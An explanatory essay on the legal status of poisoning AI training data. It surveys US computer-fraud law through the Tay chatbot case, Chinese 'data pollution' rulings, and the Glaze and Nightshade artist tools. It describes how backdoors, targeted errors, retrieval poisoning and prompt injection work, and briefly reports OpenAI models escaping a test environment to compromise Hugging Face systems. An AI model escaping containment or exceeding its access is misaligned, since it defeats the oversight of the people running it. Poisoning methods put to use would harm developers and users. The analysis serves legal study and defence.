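# The legal status of deliberately poisoning AI training data

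## What training-data poisoning is and which laws can reach it

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting data so that an AI model trained on it behaves worse or differently. Artists do it to protect their images from unwanted use, protesters to damage AI systems, and saboteurs to plant hidden faults. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, traces the first known attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated detection signatures for computer worms.

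Lawmakers who mention poisoning have tended to place duties on the developer. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires measures to prevent and detect it. In a 2026 article for Stuff, three Monash University academics called the legal position of the person who does the poisoning "less clear", and named American and British computer-misuse law and AI companies' terms of service as the likely candidates. Whether either applies depends a good deal on how the material got into the model, so this section first explains how poisoning works.

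### From web page to model

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns in stages, and different people supply the data at each one.

Collecting training data starts with a crawler, a program that gathers web pages automatically. Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages, gives a fair picture of what crawlers reach. Crawlers miss a lot because many site owners turn them away with technical blocks or legal terms. The developer then filters out duplicates and junk, which is a real obstacle for a poisoner, and may have another model rewrite what remains. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports finding reader comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages scanned from a late-2025 Common Crawl release. It concludes that comments could carry poison all the way into training data, but that only some kinds of poison survived automatic rewriting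 and that automated advertising did not work as a carrier.

In pretraining, the model processes the filtered text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it) to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. There is too much text for people to check. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens. Even in a large dataset, a small number of poisoned documents can affect the model. In one 2025 experiment, about 250 were enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

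Pretraining produces a model that can continue any text but is not yet a good assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of high-quality answers. In preference training, people or other AI systems compare answers and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then uses its scores to train the main model. NIST notes that both fine-tuning and preference training may draw on large numbers of outside contributors. A poisoner could therefore sign up for the work.

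Some systems keep learning after release. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) gives the example of a spam filter that adds users' reports of wrongly sorted messages to its training data, so anyone with an account can help train it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay similarly learned from its users' messages.

### What a poisoner can aim for

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks by their aim and illustrates them with a program that distinguishes pictures of dogs from pictures of parrots. Suppose a simpler version of that program stores 100 labelled photographs, gives each new photograph the label of the stored one it most resembles, and never errs when the stored labels are correct.

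One aim is general degradation, which means making the model worse overall. Someone picks 20 of the 100 photographs at random and flips their labels. A new picture now has a one-in-five chance of matching a wrongly labelled one, so about a fifth of the answers are wrong. The owner will probably notice. NIST says ordinary accuracy tests usually catch this sort of damage, and Cinà and colleagues add that a large share of wrong labels itself looks suspicious.

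A poisoner who wants a targeted error needs to change far less of the training data. To make a model classify one particular black dog as a parrot, the poisoner only has to change the label on the training photograph that most resembles it. The model's other classifications stay the same or nearly the same. Cinà and colleagues describe a commercial version in which a company sends people large amounts of spam containing a competitor's name, until their mail filters learn to associate the name with spam and discard the competitor's real messages.

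A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a chosen signal, called the trigger, is present. To create one, the poisoner adds a yellow sticker to a few of the dog photographs and labels them as parrots. If the sticker counts for enough in the comparison, the model labels any dog with a sticker as a parrot, without affecting how it labels other dogs. Researchers did this in 2017 to a classifier of traffic signs, which then classified stop signs with a yellow sticker as speed-limit signs. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or a phrase.

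The difference matters legally as well as technically, because a developer whose model has degraded generally has a reason to investigate and a loss it can show. With a targeted error or a backdoor, the developer may have neither until someone exploits it, and by then the evidence of who planted it may be gone.

### Poisoning what a model looks up

Many chatbots also search the web or a document store when they answer, and put what they find into the reply. Planting false material in those sources, called retrieval poisoning, changes the answer but not the model itself.

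News reports often confuse the two. In February 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier described a journalist's stunt under the headline *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026). The journalist had published a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and cited an invented championship as proof. Within 24 hours Google's AI products and ChatGPT were repeating it. That is too fast for the pipeline above, so the systems had almost certainly found the page by searching. The chatbots also seemed to take the page more seriously for a while after the journalist added a line saying it was not satire, whereas a model that had learned the page in training would not have reflected later edits.

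Chinese media use the word "poisoning" for the business of planting product reviews and invented experts where chatbots will find them. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, told 北京青年报 (Beijing Youth Daily), in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), that the first question is whether the problem arose during the model's training or while it was retrieving material for an answer. In the second case, according to Lian, someone has planted doctored material in the sources the model draws on.

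Retrieval poisoning can be very effective. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's guide, cites an experiment in which five planted texts per question, in a store of millions, produced the attacker's answer 90% of the time. But it is easier to fix than a poisoned model, which may need retraining. The operator can delete or block the page, though copies elsewhere may still spread the falsehood. It is also easier to argue that someone has damaged a program when the model itself has been poisoned, because the program has changed.

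### Four ways in

Poison reaches a model by one of four routes, and the cases taken up below follow them.

The poisoner may publish poisoned data on their own site or in their own work and wait for a crawler to collect it. Artists who use Nightshade, a tool that alters an image so that a model learns the wrong thing from it, do this, and so do people who build traps for crawlers. AI companies that corrupt their own outputs to spoil distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) are in a similar position. All of them act on their own property, and the other side comes to collect the data. Some publishers of training collections distribute lists of web addresses instead of the content, so an attacker can also buy a lapsed domain on the list and change what is there. Vectra AI cites research from 2023 that put the price of poisoning 0.01% of either of two large image collections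 this way at $60. This variant is more awkward because the buyer owns the site but takes advantage of its having been selected when it held different content.

The poisoner may instead put the material on somebody else's platform, as an edit to Wikipedia, a joke on Reddit, a comment under a news story, or a message to a chatbot that learns from its users. The host of that platform has rules, which the poisoner has often agreed to by opening an account. But the host and the AI developer are often different companies, and a promise to the host does not automatically create an obligation to the developer.

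Developers also buy data and pay people to label it. The law firm Penningtons, in *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, says most real-world AI deployments are most vulnerable in this supply chain. A supplier who delivers corrupted data usually has a contract with the customer or a middleman, so the injured side has a named party to pursue and a written standard to enforce.

The remaining route is access to the developer's own systems, by an employee or by an intruder with stolen credentials. This can take little skill. Vectra AI reports that a 2023 exercise found more than 8,000 misconfigured private software stores exposed on the internet, about 70% of which would let a stranger write to them. Computer-crime statutes fit this route best because legislators wrote them with intruders in mind, although an employee who was authorized to log in is a harder case.

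### Crime, tort and contract

The same act can be a crime, a tort and a breach of contract at once, or none of them. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or interference with another person's property, for which the injured person can sue without having had any agreement with the wrongdoer. In outline, the three work like this in the United States and England:

| | Who brings the case | What that side must prove | What follows |
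| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crime | The state, normally through a prosecutor | The forbidden act and the state of mind that the offence requires, beyond reasonable doubt | Fine or prison |
| Tort | The person harmed | A recognised wrong and, usually, harm that it caused, as more likely than not | Compensation, sometimes an order to stop |
| Breach of contract | The other party to the agreement | A binding agreement, a broken term and, for substantial compensation, a resulting loss, as more likely than not | Compensation, sometimes an order to perform or stop |

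Some statutes straddle the rows. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US computer-crime law, also lets certain victims sue.

Three questions recur in the poisoning cases. The first is intent, or what the poisoner meant to bring about. An artist who wants to be left alone may be in a different legal position from someone who wants a product to fail. The second is authorisation, or whether the poisoner had permission to use the computer or to do what they did to it. The third is causation, or whether this poison produced the harm rather than some other flaw among trillions of tokens.

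Contract is the narrowest of the three branches. The Monash academics thought that interfering with a model would probably breach the AI company's terms of service, which is plausible for a registered user of the company's chatbot. But a painter who uploads altered pictures to a personal website and has never opened an account with the company hasn't agreed to those terms.

A negligence claim could fail for a different reason, because courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss, where nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) list this rule among the reasons why lawsuits over poor software security almost never end in a clear ruling on liability. Those lawsuits are against careless companies, but a developer suing a poisoner for negligence to recover the cost of retraining would face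 the same rule. Since the poisoning is deliberate, a claim for deliberate interference is more natural.

Musser and colleagues observe that many attacks on AI systems don't involve the unauthorised access that much of the CFAA requires. They expect prosecutors to have other criminal charges available. If someone tricked a self-driving car by putting tape on a stop sign and people were hurt, they think a charge of endangerment would probably work. For attacks that cause financial loss, they suggest wire fraud, the US crime of cheating people by electronic communication. But wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, which would be hard to show in a protest or an artist's attempt to keep pictures out of a training set.

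### No ruling yet on poisoned web data

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether it is unlawful to poison web data that someone else then uses to train a model. The legal literature consists of predictions. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) judged it plausible that some poisoning attacks violate the CFAA, if courts read the statute in certain ways. More than three years ago, Musser and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of lawyers, engineers and officials, advised against new anti-hacking laws for AI and preferred to see how the courts would handle the matter.

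The nearest decision comes from China. A company in Sichuan that sells stock-keeping software found that searches for its product led to a competitor's website. The competitor had used AI to write tens of thousands of reviews, with titles built from questions customers type into search engines. A district court in Wuxi held that this was unfair competition that diverted customers, filled the internet with junk and caused "data pollution" (数据污染) (央视网, CCTV's news site, *警惕套路！利用AI批量生成软文“搭车”引流被判侵权*, 2026). It awarded 3,000 yuan, a little over 400 US dollars. The judgment is in force, and China's Supreme People's Court included it in its 2026 list of model unfair-competition cases (荔枝新闻, *关注！用AI写竞品测评引流被判赔3000*, 2026).

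CCTV warned of "poisoning" in AI search in a subheading of its report, but the case was a dispute between two competitors over search traffic. Nobody had to show that a model had learned anything from the reviews. The case is therefore weak authority on training data, though it suggests why a claimant might prefer a claim that doesn't require such proof. Chen Bing (陈兵) and Zhu Jiayi (朱家熠), competition-law scholars at Nankai University, explain in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026) that under Chinese law a business that invents rankings or ratings can be liable for false promotion even if no AI system ever quoted them and no customer believed them. A claim that someone disrupted the AI service itself is harder to prove. In their view, a chatbot repeating a falsehood does not establish disruption, and a single bad answer proves little because the same question can produce different answers. They would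 look for repeated tests over time, compared with records of what the accused posted and when.

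## The Tay chatbot and the US computer-fraud statute

American scholars who write about poisoning and computer crime often discuss Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. No prosecution or lawsuit appears to have followed. Tay is still a good test of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), because the people responsible sent messages to a program that Microsoft had invited the public to talk to and didn't break into anything.

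### What Tay's users did

Microsoft put Tay on Twitter and two other messaging services on 23 March 2016. The chatbot imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American, and Microsoft promoted it with the line "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (Fortune, 2016). Users of the message board 4chan spent several hours trying to provoke it, with modest results. Late in the afternoon someone found that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and within minutes another user had posted instructions on 4chan. Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. The company blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that it did not describe.

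Accounts differ on how much Tay learned from its users. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, treats the incident as genuine poisoning: users skewed the training data through the repeat function, and Tay then began to generate offensive material itself. A 2016 report from The Verge, reproduced by Zeus News, found that many of the nastiest tweets were copied directly from users, though some odd ones came unprompted. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

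That reply is weaker evidence that Tay learned from its attackers than it looks, because a program built on a large body of internet text could have produced it before any troll reached it. Better evidence would be Tay's answers to the same questions before and after the attack, or a log of what entered its training data, but Microsoft does not appear to have published either. Copying probably explains most of the worst tweets, though how much learning contributed is unknown.

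Whether Tay learned from a sentence or merely repeated it on command matters under the CFAA, because only learning would have changed the program.

### What the CFAA forbids

Four of the CFAA's offences could apply to poisoning. The access offence, § 1030(a)(2)(C), applies to a person who obtains information from a "protected computer" by deliberately using it "without authorization" or by going beyond the access they were given. Courts read "protected computer" to cover practically any computer connected to the internet.

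The other three, in § 1030(a)(5), concern damage. Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)* reprints their wording. Clause (A), called the damage offence below, is the most important for poisoning. It applies to a person who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer. Clauses (B) and (C) cover people who cause damage after accessing a computer without permission.

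| Provision | Forbidden act | State of mind about the harm | Must the access be unauthorised? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a)(2)(C) | Accessing a computer and obtaining information | None required | Yes, or beyond what was authorised |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending something that causes damage | Intent to cause damage | No, but the damage must be |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer and causing damage | Recklessness | Yes |
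| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer and causing damage and loss | None required | Yes |

Under clause (B), recklessness is enough only for someone who had no right to be on the computer at all. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) discusses the clause in relation to OpenAI models that escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The firm suggests that a company could be liable for recklessness if it deliberately disables a model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks. Clause (B) would not cover a Tay user who was careless about the consequences, because the user had permission to send messages.

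### When access is unauthorised

Until 2021, the federal appeals courts disagreed about what it means to exceed authorised access. The courts covering Illinois, Massachusetts and Texas, among other states, held that it included using access for an improper purpose, which could mean breaking a website's terms of service. Those covering New York and California required something closer to getting past a technical barrier.

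The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the narrower reading of the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He was entitled to use the database, but only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded authorised access. The test, which it described as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", is whether a person can enter a computer system, or a particular area within it, regardless of motive.

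An analysis on Lawfare, a legal affairs site, concluded that the CFAA is now fundamentally a trespass statute, under which breaking a promise online is not a crime. It also pointed to a footnote in which the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can limit access, which leaves some room to argue that a contract or written policy can too. At least one trial court has since held that a letter is not enough to bar access to a public website. In *L'Occitane v. Zimmerman Reed*, a federal court in California ruled that the site's owner could not withdraw permission from unwanted visitors just by writing to them, as ZwillGen's *Federal Court Rules Cease-and-Desist Letter Insufficient to Revoke Authorization for CFAA Claim* (2024) explains.

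The Ninth Circuit, whose region includes that court, had already considered access to public websites in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ used automated programs to copy public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about their staff. LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit thought that access to pages anyone can view without a password is probably never "without authorization", because such pages don't restrict who can see them. This was a ruling on a temporary order, not a final judgment. hiQ later lost on a different ground when the trial judge found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, so someone who breaks a site's terms can still owe damages under contract law.

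Under these decisions, the access offence is a poor fit for Tay because anybody with a Twitter account could send it messages. The offence also requires the person to obtain information, whereas a poisoner puts information in and may take none out. The definition of exceeding authorised access, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, covers altering information as well as obtaining it, but does not remove this requirement. Reading Tay's replies might be enough to meet it, because courts have interpreted it broadly.

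Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, would interpret the access offence more broadly. Kilovaty (2024) argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that a chatbot's content restrictions are a gate made of code, and that a user who words a message to get round them has passed through it without authorisation. Tay did have such restrictions, giving stock answers on a few sensitive topics. But "repeat after me" seems to have been available to every user, and no one has identified a restriction that it bypassed. Kilovaty also acknowledges the legal scholar Orin Kerr's distinction between a real barrier and a mere speed bump, and a filter that users can get past by rephrasing a sentence looks more like a speed bump.

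A more fundamental difficulty is deciding where one part of a chatbot ends and another begins. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) examines prompt injection, in which crafted text makes a model disregard its instructions. Under *Van Buren*, a person with permission to use only one area of a computer exceeds that permission by obtaining information from another. If the input box and the model behind it are separate areas, a user who extracts secrets from the model may have committed the offence. If the offence requires the user to enter the second area in some sense, the user probably has not committed it. The paper compares that user to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks someone inside into revealing a secret.

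### Why the damage offence works differently

Whether Tay's users committed the damage offence is a separate question. In clause (A), "without authorization" describes the damage, not the access, so someone with permission to send messages to a computer can still be guilty of damaging it.

In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a union flooded a housebuilder with phone calls and emails during a labour dispute. The Sixth Circuit allowed the company's claim under clause (A) to proceed because the flood had reduced the company's ability to send and receive calls and email. It rejected the claims under clauses (B) and (C) because the company had not adequately alleged that the union lacked permission to contact it. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), the Fifth Circuit likewise held that a man's IT job, which included deleting files, didn't authorise the particular damage he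 did.

This gives prosecutors a better way to charge people who poison a system through its ordinary input. The prosecutors would have to prove transmission, intent and damage.

Transmission is the easiest of these to establish when the poisoner sends the material directly to the system. Albert and colleagues cite a 2023 ruling in which a trial court understood "program", "information", "code" and "command" as things that can be sent to a computer to make it do something. A chat message would qualify. A 2008 case gives some support to a narrower reading. The Boston transit authority tried to stop students from giving a conference talk about how to ride its trains for free, arguing that the talk would transmit harmful information. The judge observed at a hearing that "information" is listed with three technical terms and probably means something equally technical. That case differs, though,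 because the students planned to speak to an audience rather than send anything to a computer.

The law is much less clear when the victim's own crawler fetches the data. In *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a student article about text planted for AI agents to read, Khanna doubts that someone who merely posts text on a web page causes its transmission to the agent's computer, given the automated decisions in between.

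Intent would be hard to prove. Courts have taken "intentionally" to mean that the result was the person's conscious objective, and for clause (A) that result is the damage. Many of the people who typed slurs at Tay may have wanted only a shocking screenshot. Intent would be easier to prove against someone who wrote on 4chan that they hoped to ruin the bot for everyone. Prosecutors would also have to connect individual users to a result that thousands of messages produced together, unless they could prove an agreement and charge a conspiracy.

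### What counts as damage

Under the CFAA, damage means "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of a system, or of programs, data or other information. The statute doesn't define integrity, so the court in *Pulte* turned to the Oxford English Dictionary, whose definitions include an "uncorrupted condition" and "soundness". The court concluded that a transmission causes damage if it "weakens a sound computer system" or makes data or a system less useful to the owner.

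Erasing data is the plainest example. Jacob Citrin decided to leave the property business that employed him and compete with it. Before returning his work laptop, he ran a program that erased its files beyond recovery. In *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), the Seventh Circuit allowed the company's CFAA claim to proceed. The court hesitated to call pressing a delete key a "transmission", because almost any typing would then qualify, but it accepted that installing the erasing program was enough.

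Interfering with a computer can count as damage even if no data is erased. In *United States v. Mitra* (2005), the same court upheld the conviction of a man whose radio signals disrupted the computer that assigned channels to the emergency services. But in *Garelli Wong v. Nichols* (2008), a federal court in Illinois found no damage when an employee of an accountancy recruitment firm copied confidential files before leaving, because the originals were as complete and usable as before. The statute's definition of damage does not cover a loss of confidentiality.

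These cases support treating the corruption of a model as damage, at least when it makes the model less useful. They may also cover hidden faults. If integrity includes soundness, a model can be damaged even though it still passes its usual tests, just as a bridge with a concealed crack is damaged before anyone drives over it. No court appears to have applied the definition to a trained model in this way.

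### Loss, the $5,000 threshold and private lawsuits

Loss is separate from damage and is mostly money spent. It includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, working out what happened and restoring the system, and also revenue lost because service was interrupted. In *Van Buren* the Court tied both damage and loss to technological harms such as corrupted files. Microsoft's embarrassment over Tay would not count, even if it cost the company a lot of money.

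Victims can sue under § 1030(g) for compensation or a court order, but they must show one of a few listed harms, such as physical injury or a threat to public health or safety. Most business claimants rely on a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. That threshold is low, since three engineers who each spend two eight-hour days on an incident at $100 an hour cost $4,800 before any retraining. A loss of the same size can also raise the damage offence from a misdemeanour, with a maximum of one year in prison, to a felony, with a maximum of ten years for a first offence.

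A victim must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The discovery date matters for backdoors, which may go unnoticed for more than two years.

The wording of clause (C) is "damage and loss", so a claimant needs both. Albert and colleagues suggest, contrary to that wording, that the cost of responding to an attack might be enough even where there was no damage.

### How scholars have applied the CFAA to poisoning

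The 2018 paper *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* argues that some poisoning attacks plausibly violate the US computer-fraud statute. It discusses an experiment in which researchers poisoned a medical dataset and changed the doses of a tenth of the patients by 359%. On its reasoning, a prosecutor could treat the poisoned examples as code that the attacker transmitted and that damaged the model. The paper's analysis of Tay is more tentative. For a system that has an open-ended purpose and learns from its users, the paper leaves open when innocent inputs become malicious and at what point the system is damaged.

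Two years later, two of its four authors reached a firmer conclusion with Jonathon Penney and Bruce Schneier in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*. The paper describes a hypothetical online service that classifies images and retrains itself on users' feedback. A legitimate customer who cannot see the training data or the algorithm attacks the service by submitting misleading corrections. The paper calls this a *prima facie* violation of the damage offence, meaning that the elements appear to be present before any defence is considered, because the queries are probably code or commands, the attacker knowingly sends them, and corrupting the system very likely impairs its integrity or availability. It uses Tay as the standard example.

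The same paper reaches the opposite conclusion about evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to get a wrong answer but leaves the model unchanged. On this view, someone who disguises malicious software so that an antivirus program passes it has not damaged the antivirus program. The 2018 paper leaned more toward counting evasion as damage, even when it involved only stickers on a stop sign that confuse a self-driving car. The later position seems better because it limits the offence to cases in which the computer is worse off afterwards, rather than extending it to every successful deception.

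If most of the offensive tweets came from a repeat function, most of the attack was closer to evasion than to poisoning, which undermines the use of Tay as an example of poisoning. The 2020 paper assumes that Tay trained on its conversations and that this training explains its behaviour. The paper's legal argument is therefore stronger for its hypothetical image classifier than for Tay.

By 2024 Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar had become more cautious. They still think damage is likely when an attack corrupts a model in a lasting way or changes its output to other, innocent users. But they add that it may be hard to prove an attack caused a particular bad behavior, because large models develop abilities and behaviors that their makers didn't plan. Siva Kumar and Albert worked on all three papers, so the rough agreement among them so far largely reflects the views of one small group.

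### Impaired, or working as designed?

A lawyer for one of Tay's users would probably argue that nothing had broken, because Microsoft built the program to learn from conversation and it did. On this argument, Microsoft made a design mistake by failing to foresee what strangers on the internet would say, and the users did nothing to the computer by talking to Tay.

This argument has some merit, but it can't be a complete answer, because computers under attack often do exactly what their designers intended. Citrin's laptop worked perfectly when it erased his employer's files, and the housebuilder's system may have handled each of the union's emails correctly. In both cases the courts looked at what the owner was left with, so a program that accepts harmful input can still be damaged by it.

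However, the owner must show that the program got worse, not just that it changed, because every message changes a system that learns from messages. Suppose a spam filter wrongly discards one genuine email in 1,000. Users with a grudge then spend a week reporting genuine mail as spam, and the filter starts discarding 50 in 1,000. The owner can show that the filter got worse by running the same test emails through the new version and a saved copy of the old one. If the owner can also retrain the filter without the false reports, that can show the reports were the cause. A court that followed *Pulte* would readily call that an impairment.

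Tay had no comparable job. Microsoft wanted it to be entertaining, and an entertaining conversation has no correct answers to mark it against. One could measure how often Tay produced racial slurs, and Microsoft would presumably say that a chatbot that does so unprompted is useless to it. That is reasonable for slurs but would be troubling as a general rule, because whether a user had committed a crime would depend on whether the owner disliked the output. *Van Buren* ended a similar problem when it stopped website owners from turning breaches of their terms into access offences.

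The 2024 paper's test is whether the effect lasts or reaches other users, which avoids most of that difficulty. Asking Tay to repeat a slur would not meet this test because, although other people could see the tweet, Tay would have answered the next person's ordinary question the same way as before. If users taught Tay to volunteer slurs to strangers, there would be a reasonable case that they impaired its integrity. The public record doesn't show how often that happened.

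Microsoft could instead argue that Tay became unavailable, but that happened because Microsoft switched it off. In *Pulte* and *Mitra*, by contrast, the transmissions themselves interfered with normal use. The cost of a sensible shutdown looks more like loss than damage, so it would help Microsoft only once it had proved damage some other way.

Tay's users sent it English sentences, many of them vile but lawful to say to a person. Albert and colleagues think a defendant could also invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech to argue for a narrow reading of the damage offence. But they note that an appeals court has held that instructions meant to be followed mechanically get less protection than ordinary speech, and a command to a chatbot may count as such an instruction. The First Amendment argument seems more promising for a user who only held an offensive conversation than for one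 who set out to corrupt a spam filter.

### The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research

Security researchers have to attack systems to find out whether an attack works, which could expose them to the same charges. In May 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would not bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must work in a way designed to avoid harm to the public and use what they learn mainly to improve security. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify. Prosecutors must also avoid charging people for simply violating a website's terms, Robertson reported in The Verge (*Justice Department pledges not to charge security researchers with hacking crimes*).

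Someone who poisons a model on their own machine doesn't need such a policy, because the owner has agreed to the damage. The policy matters for experiments on live services. A researcher who finds an ordinary security flaw can fix it and report it, but one who successfully poisons a system that learns from its users may worsen the answers other people get, and may be unable to undo the damage. Sending a few harmless, recognisable samples to see whether the system learns them would fit the policy much better than trying to degrade the system.

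The policy binds only prosecutors, and the department can withdraw it. Private companies can still sue under § 1030(g), and some take a broad view of hacking. In 2024, OpenAI told a court that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT by giving it deceptive prompts. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) lists copyright and contract law as further sources of risk. More than 350 researchers and other experts have signed an open letter asking for legal protection for independent AI testing.

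### California Penal Code § 502

States also have their own computer-crime laws, and California's matters most because so many AI companies are based there. Albert and colleagues describe § 502 of the state's Penal Code as very similar to the CFAA, but it is broader in some respects. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that § 502 does not require unauthorised access. Several of its offences require only that a person knowingly gain access and then do something to the data without permission.

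One of these offences, § 502(c)(4), covers a person who knowingly accesses a computer system and without permission "adds, alters, damages, deletes, or destroys" data or programs. The word "adds" suits poisoning because most poisoners add examples to a dataset and leave the existing ones alone. A prosecutor wouldn't need to show that the model had become worse, so the argument would be about permission. Microsoft permitted the public to add messages to Tay's conversations, and a defendant would argue that this permission included offensive ones.

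Section 502(c)(8) makes it an offence to knowingly introduce a "computer contaminant" into a computer or network. The statute defines the term more narrowly than it sounds, as a set of computer instructions designed to modify, damage, destroy, record or transmit information without the owner's intent or permission, and names viruses and worms as examples. A mislabelled photograph or a racist remark contains no instructions. "Repeat after me" is an instruction in the everyday sense, and a court might accept it as a computer instruction because it controlled Tay's output, but that reading would extend the clause well beyond viruses.

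The owner of an affected computer can sue under § 502(e) for compensation and a court order. The owner doesn't have to show a minimum loss of $5,000 and has three years to sue from the act or the discovery of the damage. A Californian company may therefore have a better chance under state law than under the CFAA if its loss from poisoned feedback is small, or if it can prove that the poisoner added data but not that the model was harmed.

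## Glaze and Nightshade: artists who alter their own images

Glaze and Nightshade are free programs from the University of Chicago. Artists use them to change their pictures slightly before posting them, so that a model trained on the pictures learns something false. This is defensive poisoning, which means poisoning one's own material to discourage or punish its unauthorised use in training. In 2025 the University of Cambridge put the tools' combined downloads at almost nine million. Artists who use the tools are in a stronger legal position than Tay's users, because they alter only their own files and send nothing to the AI company.

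### How Glaze disguises a style

A person can imitate a working artist by fine-tuning a free image generator on as few as 20 of the artist's pictures, which takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to spoil the imitation.

Image generators rely on a component called a feature extractor, which turns each picture into a list of numbers summarising its content and style. Pictures with similar lists lie close together in what engineers call feature space. Two pictures can look almost identical to a person and still lie far apart there. Glaze takes advantage of this in three steps:

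1. It picks a target style that differs clearly from the artist's own, such as a Van Gogh oil painting.
2. It makes a copy of the picture in that style, with the same subject and layout.
3. It searches for a small change to the original that moves its features towards those of the restyled copy.

Call the picture x, the target style T, the restyled copy Ω(x, T) and the feature extractor Φ. Glaze looks for the change δ that minimises

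Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p

where Dist is the distance in feature space, |δ| measures how visible the change is to people, and p is the most the artist will tolerate. Because the original and the copy show the same scene, most of the change goes into style. The artist posts x + δ and uses the restyled copy only as a guide.

To test this, Shan and colleagues fine-tuned models on the work of living and historical artists, with and without Glaze applied. They then asked working artists to compare the models' imitations with the originals and rate how well Glaze had protected the work.

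| What the imitator did | Artists who rated the protection successful |
| --- | --- |
| Trained on unaltered pictures | 4.6% |
| Trained on Glazed pictures | 93.3% |
| Trained on a mixture, a quarter of it Glazed | 87.2% |
| Added noise to Glazed pictures or compressed them, then cleaned up the imitations | Just over 85% |

These ratings slightly overstate Glaze's protection, because the artists also counted it as a success when the imitation was simply ugly, and most of them had a stake in the tool working. Glaze helps established artists less because their older pictures are already in circulation. The University of Chicago team also warns that it does little for styles the underlying model can already imitate, such as impressionism.

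### How Nightshade corrupts a concept

Nightshade changes what a model learns about a thing instead of a style. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* gives the example of teaching a model that cars look like cows. The artist confirms a one-word tag for the picture's main subject, "car". Nightshade then alters the picture so that its features resemble a cow's, and the artist posts it with the word "car" in or near the caption. People still see a correctly captioned car. A model that trains on enough of these pictures links "car" to the features of a cow and starts drawing cows when people ask for cars.

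VentureBeat's *Nightshade, the free tool that poisons AI models, is now available* points out that Nightshade affects all users of a poisoned model. Glaze mostly affects the person who fine-tuned a model on the Glazed pictures.

In the developers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered images were enough to corrupt one concept in SDXL, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they attacked 250 concepts at once, the model could no longer produce meaningful images. The attack needs few images because even an enormous training set may contain only a small number of pictures of any one thing.

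Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison* says instead that disrupting a large model takes millions of poisoned images, and that an artist acting alone will achieve nothing. The difference is partly one of scale, because the SDXL experiments continued training an existing model on a fairly small set of new pictures, whereas a company training from scratch on billions will have far more clean pictures of cars. No company appears to have reported that Nightshade damaged a commercial model, so its effect outside the laboratory is unknown.

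### Removing the alterations

Both tools fail if someone can clean the pictures before training. In June 2024 Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr published an attack called the noisy upscaler, which adds a lot of random noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to fill in what the noise covered. In a reply, the University of Chicago team confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0, but said it also destroyed detail, especially in faces and textured work. They released version 2.1 to resist the attack, and the project's page now offers 2.2.

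Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, found a weakness that is harder to patch. Anyone can download the tools, so an attacker can run ordinary pictures through them to collect as many before-and-after examples as needed. Foerster and colleagues trained a network on such examples to reconstruct only the alteration. LightShed then subtracts any alteration it detects in a new picture. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this success to the alterations being more regular than the pictures that contain them.

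If a company detects a Nightshade image and leaves it out of the training set, it has done what many artists wanted. Detection hurts the artist only if the company then removes the alteration and trains on the image.

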